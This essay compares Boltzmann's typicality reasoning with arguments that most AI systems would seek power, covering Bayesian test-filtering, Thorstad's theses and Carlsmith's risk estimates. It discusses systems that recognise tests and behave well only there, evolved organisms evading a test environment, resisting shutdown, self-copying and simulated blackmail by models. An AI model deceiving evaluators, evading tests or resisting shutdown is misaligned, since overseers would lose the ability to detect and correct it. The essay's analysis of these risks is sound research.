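Physicists also draw conclusions about one system from what is true of most possible states. A gas that starts at the bottom of a box soon fills the whole box, and nobody sees it gather at the bottom again, although the laws governing its molecules work equally well in reverse. In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Goldstein defends Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century explanation of this behavior.

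A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look alike to us, such as all those in which the gas fills the box evenly. Boltzmann's entropy measures how large a macrostate is:

S = k log |Γ|

Here |Γ| is the macrostate's volume in the space of all microstates, and k is a constant. Letting N molecules use the whole box instead of only the lower half multiplies the volume by 2^N. With 100 molecules, only about one microstate in 10³⁰ has them all in the lower half. With 10²⁰ molecules, roughly the number in four cubic centimetres of air, the share is one in a number with about 30 billion billion digits. Equilibrium, in which the gas is evenly spread, therefore takes up almost the entire space. Goldstein argues that a gas that starts out of equilibrium will soon reach it unless its initial microstate or the laws of motion are extraordinarily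 special.

Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann that reversing every molecule's velocity would send a gas back to its earlier state, and Ernst Zermelo objected that almost every gas will eventually return close to its starting state. Boltzmann accepted both points, because he had claimed only that the great majority of microstates behave as expected. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of 1,000 ones has a nonzero probability, and concludes that his dice are loaded because he has never seen such a run. Loschmidt's reversed gas, like a safe AI design, is an exception that doesn't refute the claim about typical cases.

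Later critics have asked why volume is the right measure. *Probability as typicality* raises this question and adds that typicality alone doesn't settle whether a given initial state is well-behaved. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) offers a tentative justification and cites only one earlier attempt. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) describes the appeal to typicality as a "peculiar way around" the problem of saying what probabilities mean in physics.

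The size of a macrostate also can't by itself explain why a gas moves into it. Suppose a wall divides the box into an upper and a lower half. There are as many evenly spread arrangements as before, but a gas below the wall will stay there. So we have to know which states the gas can reach before we can learn anything from counting them.

Goldstein accepts much of this. He requires a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon and that fits the dynamics. The usual condition is that the measure is stationary, meaning that a set of microstates keeps its size as the molecules move. Volume meets this condition.

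Physicists also need a separate assumption about how the universe began, because a universe picked at random from all possible microstates would almost certainly already be in equilibrium. Goldstein cites Roger Penrose's estimate that the universe started in a region occupying about one part in 10^(10^123) of the available volume. The typicality argument applies only within that region.

### What carries over to training

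Training also starts from random initial parameters and then follows a rule, gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose suggested measuring the share of starting points that lead to a given behaviour. This is a natural measure because it comes from the training process, and nobody chose it with power-seeking in mind. The theorems on power-seeking instead assign weight to reward functions or utilities, which developers do not draw at random.

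Volume in parameter space is a poor substitute for this measure because training does not preserve volume. Suppose each step of training halves the distance between a parameter and its best value. An interval of starting values then shrinks to about a millionth of its original length after 20 steps. Most training runs can therefore end in a small region of parameter space. This cannot happen to a gas, because its motion preserves volume in its space of possible states.

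Another difference is the size of the majority. In the three-state version of Pac-Man, exactly one third of the cases were exceptions. Goldstein, however, cares only about whether exceptions are rare enough to ignore, and he regards the difference between a measure of 1/2 and one of 3/4 as meaningless in this context. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise says that a value such as 1/3 has no significance for a measure that serves only to define "most".

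*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* also argues that the choice of measure matters little, because all absolutely continuous measures (those that give zero to any set of zero volume) agree on what "most" means. This is strictly true only if the exceptions have zero volume. If their volume is small but not zero, an absolutely continuous measure can still concentrate on them. For example, an experimenter who pumps all the gas into the lower half of a box makes a rare state certain.

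But the bias needed to do this is enormous for a gas and small for the reward functions. If we made every unusual microstate of the gas a million times as likely, they would still be far too rare to notice. In Pac-Man, giving double weight to the reward functions that favour death is enough to make the two sides equal. Even a majority of 99 per cent disappears if the exceptions get 99 times the weight. In a count of programs where each extra bit halves a program's weight, a difference of seven bits is more than enough, since it changes the weight by a factor of 128.

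### How selection changes the odds

We can calculate what selection does to an initial majority. Suppose a certain share of the candidate systems would seek power, and that training and testing let only some of the candidates through. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a system which gets through is power-seeking are

posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate of power-seeking systems / pass rate of safe systems).

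Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 candidate systems would seek power and the other 1,000 are safe, so the prior odds of power-seeking are 99 to 1. If a filter passes every safe candidate but only one in 1,000 power-seeking ones, 99 power-seeking systems and 1,000 safe ones remain, and a randomly chosen survivor has a 9 per cent chance of being power-seeking. If the filter instead passes both kinds at the same rate, the chance stays at 99 per cent.

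| How strongly the filter favours safe systems | Chance of power-seeking if the prior odds are 99 to 1 | If the prior odds are 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10 to 1 | 91 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 100 to 1 | 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.1 per cent | 0.002 per cent |

The prior odds must describe the candidates before filtering. If those odds already include a training method's inductive bias (its preference for some solutions over others), the pass rates must exclude it.

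Several modest tests can together make a strong filter, but only if they catch different power-seeking systems. Suppose the prior odds that a system is power-seeking are 99 to 1, and that safe systems pass every test. If each of three tests catches nine power-seeking systems out of ten, and the tests fail independently, passing all three favours safety by 1,000 to 1 and the chance of power-seeking falls to about 9 per cent. If the same tenth of the power-seeking systems passes all three, the ratio is only 10 to 1 and the chance is about 91 per cent. If 1 per cent of the power-seeking systems recognise every test and behave well in it, no number of such tests can bring the chance below about 50 per cent.

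A schemer has a reason to pass such tests, since deployment would give it more influence, but Carlsmith also cites a case that involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so a share of them still passed the test.

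A filter also can't select for or against behaviour that comes after it. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Evolution didn't select against this because it happened too late to affect whether they reproduced.

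Real filters may still be strong. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. He describes successful deception as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for. Buyers also act as a filter. If developers can't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects few of those robots to be in use.

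Deliberately built power-seeking systems could help researchers estimate the pass rates, but they may be easier to catch than systems that become power-seeking by accident.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

The calculation treats power-seeking as a single property, but an argument for catastrophe needs an extreme form of it. Thorstad distinguishes three theses.

| Thesis | What it claims | What the theorems provide |
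|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations | A result of this kind for POWER, when one set of options contains a copy of another |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | Results on avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, for optimal agents and for agents with random goals |
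| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | No direct result |

Even Goal Pursuit depends on how hard power is to get. Carlsmith observes that most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that can get power easily may therefore seek it even if most people in ordinary circumstances don't. But Thorstad replies that few people would want to rule the world even if they could. An agent that cares enough about what happens to others won't pursue power to that point.

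Thorstad argues that the results on shutdown support a different step in the argument, the claim that an agent whose goals would lead to human disempowerment would resist being switched off. This matters for whether people could stop such an agent, but doesn't show that agents would have such goals. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better if it keeps running. Tarsney's result on near-absolute power comes closer to the third thesis, but it assumes random goals and leaves open whether the agent would harm anyone.

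Some authors argue for the third thesis from misalignment, meaning that an AI has goals its developers did not want. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A system that is dangerous in the relevant way might care far too little about human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or it might be able to achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighs even a strong concern for people, which he calls rapid swamping.

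For example, suppose an agent assigns a value of −1,000,000 to disempowering humanity and a value of 1 to each paperclip. If taking over would give it two million extra paperclips, the paperclips outweigh the harm. But if the total value it assigns to paperclips is capped at 500,000, no number of paperclips can outweigh the harm. Two agents that care about the same two things can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

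Known cases of misalignment are much milder. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks such failures are little evidence about systems that understand language and morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

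This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail, though blackmail is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

### Where "most" enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's 2021 report sets out one of the best-known arguments for existential risk from AI. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

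| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65 per cent |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80 per cent |
| It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40 per cent |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65 per cent |
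| Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 per cent |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

Multiplying these numbers gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the premises contains the word "most". The third compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and the fourth is an existence claim about deployed systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in similar terms, claiming that "some" capable systems will develop misaligned goals and "some" of those will seek power. Thorstad holds that the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which covers a wide range of intelligent agents. That thesis would support Carlsmith's premises, but the premises could be true without it if a few deployed systems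 were dangerous enough.

Carlsmith uses a typicality claim to support the third and fourth premises. His version of instrumental convergence holds that if an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect it "in general and by default" to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. The claim covers misaligned planners, a much narrower population than systems with any possible goal. He calls it an empirical claim and allows exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might plan to supply only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, without ever considering plans to gain power for itself.

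The phrase "at least some circumstances" weakens the claim, because a system counts as a failure if it would seek unintended power in response to a single physically possible input, even one it will never receive. Suppose a system seeks power on one input in a million, at random. If it handles 1,000 inputs, the chance that it ever seeks power is about 0.1 per cent. If it handles ten million, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. The fourth premise therefore requires evidence about the inputs that deployed systems receive.

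A convincing typicality result could change Carlsmith's total substantially without settling it. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent, with the others unchanged, would bring the total to about 10 per cent, and lowering it to 10 per cent would bring the total to 1.3 per cent.

### When one system in a hundred is enough

An argument for risk can succeed even if nearly all systems are safe. If there are n independent systems and each has a probability p of seeking power, the probability that at least one does is

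1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 systems independently has a 1 per cent chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, even though the claim that most systems seek power would be false. If each system's chance is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 700 systems to reach even odds. Carlsmith makes the same point about developers. As more developers become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be careless or will accept a risk that others would not.

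The formula does not apply to 100 copies of one model. If the uncertainty is about the model's goals, the copies either all have the dangerous goal or all lack it, so the probability that at least one seeks power stays at 1 per cent. But if one does, all 100 do, so the expected number of power-seeking systems is still one.

Different models can also share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the industry's standard safety methods work perfectly. If they don't, each of 100 models has a 2 per cent chance of seeking power, independently of the rest. Each model's overall chance of seeking power is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does falls from 63 to about 43 per cent. Carlsmith also expects correlations, because if it is easy to make one such system safe, it is probably easy to make others safe too.

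A power-seeking system may also fail, or people may stop it in time. Carlsmith contrasts two cases. In one, a laboratory shuts down a system after noticing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. In the other, a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

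If c is the probability that a power-seeking system goes on to cause a catastrophe, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ.

With p = 1 per cent, n = 100 and c = 1 per cent, the result is about 1 per cent. Raising c to 10 per cent gives 9.5 per cent. Both p and c must refer to the same kind of power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues' rate of 1.4 per cent can't serve as p, because it counts minor overreach in routine tasks. The formula also leaves out catastrophes that no single system causes. Carlsmith thinks many uncoordinated systems, each doing limited harm, could together disempower humanity.

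### High stakes and thin evidence

When more is at stake, a lower probability is enough to justify action. Carlsmith compares powerful misaligned systems to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. A bridge need not withstand a nuclear attack, but a building that stores such a virus should, because even a very unlikely leak would be unacceptable. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe partly by learning from failures, and Carlsmith thinks there is much less room to learn this way when a failure can spread and resist correction. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

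Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. A precaution that lowers its probability by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Someone who accepts this reasoning doesn't need to show that most AI systems are dangerous, or even that a catastrophe is likely.

They do need a reason to believe that the precaution lowers the probability by one in 100,000. If the reduction is only one in 100 billion, the expected saving is less than a tenth of a life. High stakes therefore make it more important to estimate small probabilities well, and showing only that a catastrophe is possible does not help us choose between these two numbers. The same reasoning applies to the risks of the precaution itself. If delaying an AI system raised the probability of some equally deadly disaster by one in 100,000, the gain would disappear.

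Thorstad argues that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim, so it needs a correspondingly strong argument, and so do the public policies and large donations that rely on it. Governments and donors could use the same attention and money to address poverty, global health or climate change, where the harms are less speculative. Thorstad doesn't have to show that AI is safe to make this argument, but people who rely on a small probability need to explain where it comes from.

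Carlsmith is open about how uncertain his figures are. He reports that low and high estimates for his premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Even a 1 per cent risk would be intolerable for a laboratory that stored a deadly virus. But the 1 per cent figure is also a product of six judgements, and halving each of Carlsmith's original estimates would reduce the total from 5 to 0.08 per cent.
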